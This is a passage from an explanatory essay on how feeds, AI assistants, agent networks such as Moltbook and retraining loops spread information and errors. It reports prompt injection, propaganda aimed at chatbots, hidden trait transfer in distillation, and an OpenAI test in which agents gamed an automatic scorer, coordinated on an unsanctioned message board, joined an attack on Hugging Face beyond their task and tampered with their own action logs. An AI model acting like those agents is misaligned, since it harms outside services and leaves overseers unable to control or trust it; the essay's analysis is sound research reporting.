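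Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election, while the experiment was running. The ordinary Facebook feed probably contained less misinformation than usual, so a comparison with it may not apply to calmer periods.

All of these experiments change the feeds of a small fraction of users while everyone else's stay the same. If a platform changes the ranking for everyone, politicians and publishers learn which posts it promotes and write differently, and their posts then reach people who never use the platform. This kind of influence matters most for Harari's claim, but experiments that randomly assign individual users can't measure it. They do show that ranking can shift attitudes slightly, in a direction that depends on what the designers promote.

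### When an answer replaces the list

Chatbots and the AI summaries above search results change what people see in a different way. A conventional search engine ranks pages and lists links to them, usually with the title and a few words of each. Someone searching for the cause of the warehouse fire might see the fire service's statement, a newspaper report and a blog that blames the owner. The engine influences which one the reader opens first, but the others remain on the screen.

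An AI assistant also begins with a search. A program retrieves several pages and passes extracts from them to a language model, which writes a single answer, often with a few links. Selection happens twice, first when the program picks the pages and again as the model writes, including some of their content and omitting the rest. If the answer leaves out the fire service's statement, the reader has no sign that the statement exists. The model can also misreport a well-chosen page, an error that is unlikely with a list of links.

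The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, measured such errors in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with serious faults such as missing or misleading attributions in 31 per cent of answers. Major errors of fact or outdated information affected 20 per cent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers.

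The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since assistants use their reporting and compete for their audience. A faulty attribution does not necessarily mislead readers about the event itself, so the 20 per cent figure is a better guide than the 45 per cent figure to how often readers would form false beliefs. The assistants produced these answers in the spring of 2025, and their makers have since replaced the underlying models.

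NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots in August 2025 with false claims then in circulation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 35 per cent of answers, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 per cent to zero. Part of the increase therefore seems to have come from chatbots answering questions they had previously declined. Because NewsGuard chose false claims that were already spreading, these rates don't apply to everyday questions.

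Readers could catch many such errors by opening the sources, but few do. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and published the results as *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in only 1 per cent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits.

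Summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because they appear more often for some kinds of question than for others. Some readers also found what they needed. But almost nobody compared the summary with the pages it cited.

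## What happens when AI agents write for each other

People read the feeds and chatbot answers described so far, but programs can also pass text directly to each other. This happens on the automatic route in the warehouse example, where agents rewrite each other's stories. If the first story names the wrong street, the later versions will probably repeat the error, and a reader who compares them will find that they agree.

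The telegraph and the printing press only reproduced people's words. For decades, computers have exchanged messages that no person reads, as when a cash machine checks with a bank's computer whether an account holds enough money. But programmers fixed the meaning of those messages in advance, and the bank's computer can give only a few replies. A language model, by contrast, accepts any text as input and can produce any text in response.

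An agent's model has internal numbers that don't change while the agent is running, so another agent's post can influence the model only by becoming part of the text that it continues. At each step, the agent's program assembles this text from the operator's instructions, the agent's saved notes and whatever it has just fetched from the web. The post affects the output only while it remains in that text, unless the agent saves something from it or a developer later trains a model on it. Such training can also pass one model's traits to another.

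This arrangement has a well-known security weakness called prompt injection. The model receives the operator's instructions and the stranger's post as the same kind of text, so a command hidden in the post may work as if the operator had given it.

### How an agent takes part in Moltbook

The main natural experiment in AI agents writing for each other is Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Like Reddit, it has topic-based communities, called submolts, where agents post, comment and vote. People are only supposed to watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, says his AI assistant wrote all of the code, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*.

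Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, the program behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, describe the routine that an agent follows once its owner has installed Moltbook's instructions:

1. A timer on the owner's computer starts the agent, by default every 30 minutes.
2. The agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server.
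3. Following the checklist, it requests recent posts, which its program adds to the model's input.
4. The model produces a comment, a vote, a new post or a decision to do nothing.
5. The program sends any result to Moltbook, and the agent waits for the next signal.

No person needs to read anything between the third step and the fifth. The owner can shape the agent beforehand through its personality file, and can interrupt the routine at any time to tell it to write a particular post.

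The checklist gives the platform considerable influence over the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies to identify six changes to Moltbook's instructions between late January and early March. When the platform set a hard limit, such as a cap on how often an agent may post, agents changed their behaviour at once. General advice, such as to upvote good posts, had no effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. After a redesign at the start of March, the number of daily posts halved. Moltbook's staff could therefore steer tens of thousands of agents by editing a file, even though they could have read only a fraction of what the agents wrote.

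### The first nine days

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examines an archive of the first nine days, in which 27,269 agents produced 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments. It reports that within three to five days the agents had developed what looked like governance, trade and organised religion. The best-known religion, Crustafarianism, had five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine of survival through backup copies of an agent's personality file.

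The evidence for these institutions is thin. Zhang and colleagues identified them by searching for keywords, and governance came first with nearly 100,000 mentions. This count doesn't show whether any agent followed the rules that agents wrote about. The Crustafarian submolt had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, and almost half of all submolts became inactive within an hour of being created. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents coordinated around shared beliefs or reproduced patterns from their training data, which for most language models includes many human forums.

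They also found that reciprocity, the share of pairs in which both agents had replied to each other, was only 4.1 per cent. Later studies with more data found similar rates. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 per cent over 40 days, and *MoltNet*, by Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), reports 2.9 per cent over about a month. Zerhoudi and colleagues give a range of 22 to 60 per cent for human platforms, and found that 91.4 per cent of authors on Moltbook never returned to a discussion they had started.

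Early reports probably exaggerated how shallow the discussions were. In the nine-day archive, 88.8 per cent of comments replied directly to the original post, and no chain of replies went more than four levels deep. But Moltbook's server returns at most 100 comments per request, so a simple collection program can miss replies in long discussions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) restricted this part of its analysis to discussions that could be collected in full. Among those with at least 25 comments, only 13.2 per cent consisted entirely of direct replies to the post. Agents did sometimes answer each other's comments, but a typical discussion reached only three levels and few went beyond seven.

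### Who was behind the famous posts

Screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete made Moltbook famous within days. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen, and soon afterwards "a dumpster fire". The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the platform's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the platform had left its database unprotected. 404 Media found that this fault let anyone post as any agent.

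Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that their owners had ordered. An agent that follows its timer should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person sends orders at odd moments. Li therefore calculated a coefficient of variation for each author:

c = s / m,

where m is the average time between posts and s is the standard deviation of those times. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, c is 0. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 authors with at least three posts, 26.5 per cent fell into the regular group, 36.8 per cent into the irregular group and the rest in between.

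He then looked for the first author to post on each of six themes that had gone viral:

| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts |
|---|---|
| Machine consciousness | irregular |
| Crustafarianism | irregular |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | irregular |
| Hostility to humanity | in between (c = 0.88) |
| A secret language for agents | too few posts to classify |
| Talk of "my human" | too few posts to classify |

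Li concludes that people drove the viral episodes "overwhelmingly", but the timing evidence is weaker than that word suggests. Only four of the six authors could be classified, and 73.5 per cent of all classified authors fell outside the regular group. Four authors picked at random from those classified would all fall outside it about 29 per cent of the time (0.735⁴).

Irregular timing can also arise without any human prompting. If an agent wakes on a fixed schedule and posts with probability p each time, the coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − p). This is 0.5 for an agent that posts on three wakings out of four, and 0.89 for one that posts on a fifth of its wakings, about the same as for the first author of anti-human posts. A single long gap has a larger effect. In a hypothetical record with ten intervals of four hours and one of 48, perhaps because the owner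 had switched the computer off, the coefficient is about 1.6.

Other evidence points to a large human role. When Moltbook restarted after a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular authors made up 87.7 per cent of those who posted in the first six hours, as expected if their owners were paying the closest attention. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Agents wrote many of those posts without individual orders, but they were following the platform's suggestion.

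Ning Li also found that four accounts had written 32.4 per cent of all comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments typically appeared 12 seconds apart, so he attributes all four to one operator. Three of these accounts also wrote three of the four highest-scoring posts in the archive used by Zhang and colleagues. The top post had 730,718 upvotes, although the archive contains only 27,269 agents.

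Zhang and colleagues report that posts attempting to manipulate other agents scored six times as high as normal posts on average. But four of these posts account for more than half of the group's total score, so the average may reflect one or two operators inflating the votes rather than a general attraction to such posts.

Li also argues that human influence fades quickly in a discussion, halving after about two-thirds of a step down the chain of replies. He bases this on features such as length, which fell from 108 words in posts by irregular authors to 19 words two levels down. But length fell by almost the same amount in discussions started by regular authors, from 113 words to 22, so these figures show only that replies are shorter than posts.

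### Whether the agents changed each other

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested for influence more directly. They compared posts by meaning, much as Dolezal and colleagues compared web pages, and followed individual agents over time.

One test divided an agent's posts into blocks of ten and identified the three posts in each block with the most votes and the three with the fewest. It then checked whether the next ten posts moved closer in meaning to the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones. Repeating the calculation with randomly shuffled scores gave almost the same results, so votes had no detectable effect on what agents wrote about.

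They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts had moved no closer to the post the agent had commented on than to a randomly chosen post from the same day. Finally, they planted 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* reports that only 15 received any comments. Five of those mentioned a user or post, and most of these references were invalid or pointed to something that did not exist.

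Feng and colleagues reached a different conclusion from data on 148,000 agents. After their most upvoted post, agents posted more, and their posts matched their stated personalities less well. However, agents received the most votes in the platform's first days. An agent whose most upvoted post dates from then would have made most of its posts afterwards, even if votes had no effect on its behaviour. Agents' posts also matched their stated personalities steadily less well during their first week, however successful the agents were. Li and colleagues' shuffled comparison guards better against such coincidences, but it covers the content of posts, not their number.

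Their method would also miss an agent that repeated a single false claim from someone else's post, because it detects only lasting shifts in subject or style. Agents clearly did react to what they had just read. On 9 February, automated posts for trading a Moltbook token made up 96 per cent of the day's output. In submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 distinct posts that discussed this flood in ordinary language, and about a third of them complained about it. So the feed could affect an agent's next post, but there is little sign that it changed the agent's habits.

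### Moltbook after the first rush

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder joined its AI research unit. By then the initial surge in activity had ended. De Marzo and colleagues count 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents up to 6 October 2026. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. Each day, agents still write roughly 10,000 posts, but only a few tens of new agents join.

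Activity on Moltbook resembles activity on human platforms in some respects. A few posts attract most of the comments, and the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as it does on Twitter. This is only weak evidence that the agents behave socially, because a feed that favours new and popular posts could produce similar patterns whoever reads it. One consistent difference is that posts with twice as many comments have only about 1.7 times as many upvotes on Moltbook, compared with about twice as many on Reddit.

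### Experiments in which agents do influence each other

Moltbook might suggest that language models take little from one another, but several experiments show the opposite.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a name from the same list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent's input contained only a record of its own recent rounds and did not mention that it belonged to a larger group. Once a name happened to succeed a few times, it appeared more often in the agents' records, so they chose it more often and it succeeded again. Whole groups settled on one name without any central instruction.

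Groups settled on some names more often than chance would predict, even when individual agents had shown no preference before playing, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed the group's bias. When the researchers added a large enough minority of agents that always used the same alternative name, the rest of the group switched to it. The size of the minority needed varied greatly between models.

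*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, places agents in a simulated world where they must gather energy to survive. The agents can talk, trade and reproduce, but each has a limited lifespan. They can also write texts that remain after they die, which later agents can read, copy and change. The researchers report cooperative norms, division of labour and attempts at governance, as well as families of texts that agents developed from earlier versions. A rule can outlast the agents that wrote it, even though the underlying models never change. A language model did much of the analysis, so the label "governance" depends partly on how that model interpreted the agents' writing.

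Machines can also influence each other without a common task. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected a program that draws pictures from text to one that describes pictures. For many rounds, each description became the instruction for the next picture. The subject of the first instruction soon disappeared. Whatever the starting point, the pictures drifted towards about a dozen stock motifs, such as lighthouses and Gothic cathedrals.

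### The message board in OpenAI's test

The clearest case of agents influencing each other outside a purpose-built experiment comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 it was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, another such organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

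The cooperation began with test tasks that were impossible to solve as set, though their writers didn't know this. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing mark from the automatic scorer, and one of them started the board by asking for help. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

These messages changed what their recipients did, unlike the posts on Moltbook. One agent sent out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and other agents passed parts of them on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. The agents adopted shared signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work. Some ran experiments to get results that would be useful to the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. Of the 533 agents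 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

Much of this effort rested on the false assumption that the scorer would examine the record of the agents' actions to see how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The assumption still spread through the board and gave hundreds of agents a common project, which fits Harari's argument that information can connect the members of a network whether or not it is accurate.

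METR had unusual access, but its report has important limits. It had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI decided which period and which questions they could cover, and it could remove non-public information from the published text. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it provided computing credits that METR estimates were worth about $400,000. METR received nearly all of the relevant messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents, but it could not run the main model involved. It found that agents had tampered with about 7 per cent of the records of their own actions, only on a small scale, but it cannot rule out tampering that it missed.

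*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes research on other OpenAI agents that exchanged thousands of messages on public websites between May and July 2026.

### What makes the difference

The cases differ in what an agent retains, how often it meets the same agents and what it gains by responding to them.

| Setting | What carries over | Contact | Reward | Outcome |
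|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | little beyond the owner's files | mostly single comments | none built in | many replies, little lasting change |
| Naming game | each agent's recent rounds | repeated, with changing partners | points for matching | a shared convention |
| TerraLingua | texts that outlast their authors | repeated, in one small world | energy and survival | norms and attempts at governance |
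| OpenAI's test | messages and files on the board | repeated, over hours or days | a passing mark | joint projects and an attack |
| Picture loop | the latest picture or description | at every step | none | a few stock motifs |

Studies disagree about how much Moltbook's agents can remember. Li and colleagues list agent-level memory among the platform's features, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no persistent memory across sessions. An agent may have files for notes, but the routine gives it little reason to record whom it has met or which of its posts succeeded. If those facts never enter the model's input, they can't affect what it writes.

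The picture loop has neither a long memory nor a goal, so memory and rewards don't explain what happens in it. Each program takes its entire subject matter from the other's latest output. On Moltbook, an agent reads a stranger's post alongside its own checklist and personality file, which are reloaded each time it wakes and pull it back to its usual behaviour. The share of the input that comes from other machines therefore probably matters too.

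These comparisons don't isolate a cause, because the settings also used different models and tasks. The changes to Moltbook's checklist come closest to a controlled test, since they altered the instructions while much else stayed the same. The agents' behaviour changed accordingly. The same agents might therefore influence each other much more on a platform that told them to keep notes on each other or rewarded agreement.

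### How far machines have talked beyond people

Agents have exchanged free text on a large scale without a person reading it along the way. Moltbook alone contains millions of such messages, though nobody can say how many of them a person told an agent to write. Agents have also developed conventions and divided up work that no person assigned to them. The best evidence for this comes from laboratory games and OpenAI's test, where agents had a common goal and a record of earlier messages.

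There is no comparable evidence of a language that people cannot understand. The "secret language" on Moltbook came from an account with too few posts to classify. The OpenAI agents wrote in English, but in a dense shorthand of abbreviations and invented names. The investigators first thought PHASEONE was a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The speed and volume of the agents' messages made them harder to follow than their language did. At ten seconds per message, one person would need about 195 hours, or almost five working weeks, to read what the agents posted in five days. METR had to leave much of the reading to AI programs, which it describes as often unreliable. Willison dates OpenAI's discovery of the attack to 19 July, six days after the end of the period METR examined. During those days, the agents' messages had consequences before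 anyone responsible had read them, though whether the delay amounts to a loss of control depends on what control requires.

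## How AI output returns as training data

The agents in OpenAI's test influenced each other within hours, through text they could read while running. Machine-written text can also influence models that don't exist yet. If the story of the warehouse fire names the wrong street and developers train a new model on an archived copy, the error can persist after the agent that wrote it and the original page are gone.

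### From a web page to a new model

A text returns to the network in five steps:

1. Publication: a person or a program puts the text on a public page.
2. Crawling: a program called a crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, the archive that researchers sampled to estimate how much of the web is machine-written, has collected pages since 2007.
3. Filtering: developers run programs that discard duplicates, spam and pages that look badly written.
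4. Training: developers train a new model on the remaining text.
5. New output: people and agents write with the new model and publish some of the results, which the next crawl collects.

None of these steps normally checks whether each statement is true. A well-written false sentence passes a spam filter as easily as a true one, and if many sites repeat it in different words, the model is trained on the claim many times.

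A full turn of the loop takes months or years. AI output can reach chatbots that search the web much faster, because a page can enter the model's input minutes after publication. Correcting the page usually removes an error that came from search, but an error learned in training stays among the model's billions of internal numbers, and developers have no simple way to find and delete it. Search and training can both lead to the same false answer, so a wrong answer from a chatbot with web search doesn't prove that the error came from training.

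Developers can try to filter out machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues estimated the share of machine-written pages at 24 per cent. A filter would cut that share to about 8 per cent if it worked on all such pages as well as the open Pangram detector did on English texts written entirely by a model, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a way to detect such contamination and notes that earlier studies of retraining describe the damage but give no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection of text.

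Developers often want machine-written text because it is cheap and can supply examples that the web lacks. In one common method, called distillation, they train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". The output then becomes training data inside a company, without first appearing on the web.

### A phrase from a bad scan

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" refers to a laboratory technique that does not exist. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two 1950s articles in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The journal printed its text in two columns, and the software that digitised the pages read across the gap, joining "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

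The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared again in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably for an unrelated reason. It was likely a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

To find out which models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original articles to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense term, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, released years after GPT-3. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

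The weakest part of this account is the claim that models put the phrase back into scientific papers. Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase by April 2025, and it became more common in the 2020s as AI writing tools spread. But the increase could also come from translation software repeating the same mistake, or from dishonest authors copying one another. According to Retraction Watch (2025), investigators treat the phrase as a "fingerprint" of paper mills, which produce fake research for sale. The completion test shows only that a model can finish a passage it may have seen in training, not that it would suggest the technique to a biologist asking for advice.

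Reviewers and editors at several journals had let the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" through before a Russian chemist noticed it in 2022 and commented on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. Springer Nature retracted one article in 2024, after an investigation that found other faults. Another publisher, MDPI, changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier first defended the original phrase as a short form of "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" and later issued a correction.

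Journals therefore have a self-correcting mechanism in Harari's sense, though it is slow and uneven. But a journal's correction does not change the copies in old archives or the models already trained on them. Developers could delete every page containing the phrase before training the next model, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete the articles explaining the mistake.

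### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screens, to show her students how information reaches language models. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes how she mentioned it in blogs and wrote about it in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

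She left plenty of clues. The main author worked at a non-existent university in a non-existent city, and his name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser". The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

Chatbots still came to treat the disease as real. When she described pink eyelids, they first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Other researchers then cited the work in a peer-reviewed journal as evidence of an emerging condition, which she believes made the models more likely to treat the disease as real.

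Osmanovic Thunström designed the test around Common Crawl, but she says the models picked up her blogs "immediately". Training takes far longer than that, so the early answers probably came from web search. She also doesn't say how many answers named the disease. The journal citation is better evidence of how errors spread. The researchers who cited the fake paper can hardly have read it, because it included a statement that it was false. Their reviewed article now presents the planted story as real, and later models may learn from it.

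### Websites that few people read

Propagandists may be trying the same thing on a much larger scale. The Pravda network, unrelated to the newspaper, is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* puts the network's 2024 output at more than 3.6 million articles, or nearly 10,000 a day. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

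Because of this mismatch, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the sites appeared to target chatbots rather than individual readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The group named the tactic "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's researchers claim only a "potential intent", because they have no instructions or internal documents from the people who run the network.

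In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise this figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They say NewsGuard did not publish its full list of questions, used obscure wording designed to get past safety filters, and mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

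Researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned claims that major media had debunked, and five concerned details found only in Pravda stories. Of the answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Most of the answers that cited a Pravda site included a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

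All 34 citations came in response to the narrow questions. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations for all kinds of question. They therefore blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds the propaganda because there is hardly anything else to find.

That prediction is doubtful, since a propagandist who floods the web with an obscure claim should gain influence on that claim. Both explanations can be true at once, because a data void explains how the false story reaches the answer, while grooming refers to the publisher's intention. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) mentions earlier research suggesting that hostile states target such gaps, and Lawfare attributes some of the resulting errors to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues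 accept that someone can create a void artificially.

Neither test separates the effects of training from those of search. A cited link shows the chatbot found a page while it was answering. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link as support, so the other 17 could have come from different websites or from training. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers, but Copilot gave almost all of the Pravda citations, which suggests the two problems had different causes. To measure the effect on training, researchers would need to switch off web search and compare models trained before and after the network published a claim.

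### Why repeated copying loses variety

Vegetative electron microscopy and bixonimania are individual errors. Models trained on earlier models' output may also lose variety and accuracy overall, a process known as model collapse.

A simple statistical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model consists of just the mean and variance that define a normal distribution, or bell curve. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

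1. Take M measurements from the real world and calculate their mean and variance.
2. Draw M new values from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.
3. Calculate the mean and variance of the new values, discard the old ones, and repeat.

Each sample clusters slightly more tightly around its own mean than around the mean of the distribution it came from. The expected variance therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − 1/M) in each round. After n rounds it is

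(1 − 1/M)ⁿ

times the original. With M = 100, about 37 per cent of the variance remains after 100 rounds. Statisticians can correct the average by dividing by M − 1 instead of M, but a typical run still loses its spread at about the same rate, while a few runs with growing variance hold up the average.

Rare items disappear first. A sample of 100 has a 90 per cent chance of missing an item that occurs once in a thousand draws. If the next model only counts how often each word appears, it assigns a missing word a probability of zero, and the word can never return.

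Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem famous with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church-building with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the models deteriorated much less.

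Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that new web pages add to old ones rather than replacing them. They compared replacing the training data in every round with adding each model's output to the existing data. In tests on stories, images and molecules, replacement made the models steadily worse, while accumulation kept performance roughly level. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model, accumulation keeps the error below a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

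The bell curve shows why. If each round adds 100 new values to the pool, the values from any one model make up a shrinking share of it. The loss in round n is then a factor of 1 − 1/(M × n²), which is soon so close to 1 that the loss is negligible. The table compares three procedures with M = 100.

| Data for each new model | Expected variance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 values from the previous model | 37% |
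| 90 values from the previous model and 10 new real ones | about 95% |
| the 100 original values and everything generated since | about 98% |

### What researchers still dispute

Later studies agree that training on machine-written text doesn't always lead to collapse. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier results as showing that stability also depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the sample size changes. Sample size also matters in the bell-curve example, where samples of 10,000 would preserve 99 per cent of the variance after 100 rounds of full replacement.

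Researchers disagree about whether keeping real data in the training set is enough to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports both that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. Dohmatob and colleagues found that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, which *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) calls "a robust negative result".

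Part of this conflict comes from differing definitions of "collapse". In a 2025 position paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight in the research literature. One common definition requires performance to keep getting worse with each generation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a less strict definition, under which a model has collapsed if its expected error is much larger than it would be after training on the same amount of natural data.

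The last row of the table shows how much this choice matters. The variance settles at about 98 per cent, so there is no collapse by the first standard. But the pool now holds 10,000 values, and that many real values would have preserved 99.99 per cent of the variance. There is therefore a clear loss by the second standard, though few users would notice it.

Commercial models have continued to improve while machine-written text has spread across the web, so an early and general collapse looks unlikely. This doesn't show that the text is harmless, because developers also filter their data, keep older archives and change their training methods. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a training method that ignores words the model already predicts with high confidence, since machines are more likely to have written them. The paper reports that models trained this way could tolerate over 2.3 times as much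 synthetic data before collapse began.

A loss of rare knowledge could also go unnoticed for a long time because few tests cover it. A model might answer common questions better every year while its answers about minor languages, local history or unusual medical cases gradually get worse.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Filters look for text that is false, harmful or badly written, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait to another model through training data that show no sign of it.

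In one experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

In a more worrying version of the experiment, the number lists came from a teacher model that gave harmful advice. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Student models trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

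The effect depends on the two models being closely related. In these experiments, the student and teacher started as copies of the same base model, with the same internal numbers. Giving the teacher a new trait shifts its numbers slightly, which leaves faint statistical traces in everything it writes. When the student learns to imitate that output, its own numbers move in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small training step.

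The trait generally did not pass from teacher to student when the two came from different base models. It also did not pass when the researchers only placed the number lists in a model's input, so an agent would not pick up a trait this way by reading another agent's posts.

These conditions make the effect more relevant to distillation inside a company than to the open web. A developer who builds a new model from an earlier version's output may start from the same internal numbers. Web text, by contrast, comes from many unrelated models and people, and a model trained from scratch starts with new random numbers. Within a family of related models, however, even a careful reader of the training data could not find the hidden trait.

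### A model of people and machines together

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which people learn from each other and from AI, and developers then retrain the AI on what people have come to believe. Research on model collapse usually doesn't include people in this loop.

The model follows two quantities from one round to the next. Social distortion, e, measures how far people's beliefs are from the truth on average. AI distortion, q, measures the same for AI output. Their values in the next round, e′ and q′, are

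e′ = m × e + b × q

q′ = (1 − g) × e + g × q,

where

m = (1 − d) × (1 − u) × a

b = (1 − d) × u × (1 − k).

The number m is the part of people's distortion that survives as they talk to each other, and b is the part of the AI's distortion that reaches them and survives. The other symbols have these meanings, with invented values for an illustrative example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
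| a | how strongly people and platforms amplify a distortion as they pass it on | 1.6 |
| d | share of distortion that checking or forgetting removes in each round | 0.2 |
| u | share of people's information that comes from AI | 0.5 |
| k | share of AI distortion that a filter removes before it reaches people | 0 |
| g | weight of older data when developers retrain the AI | 0.5 |

If g is below 1, distortions die out when m + b is less than 1 and grow when the sum is more than 1. To see why, suppose e and q both equal 1. In the next round, q′ is still 1, because its two weights add up to 1, while e′ equals m + b. If m + b is less than 1, people's beliefs improve first and the retrained AI follows.

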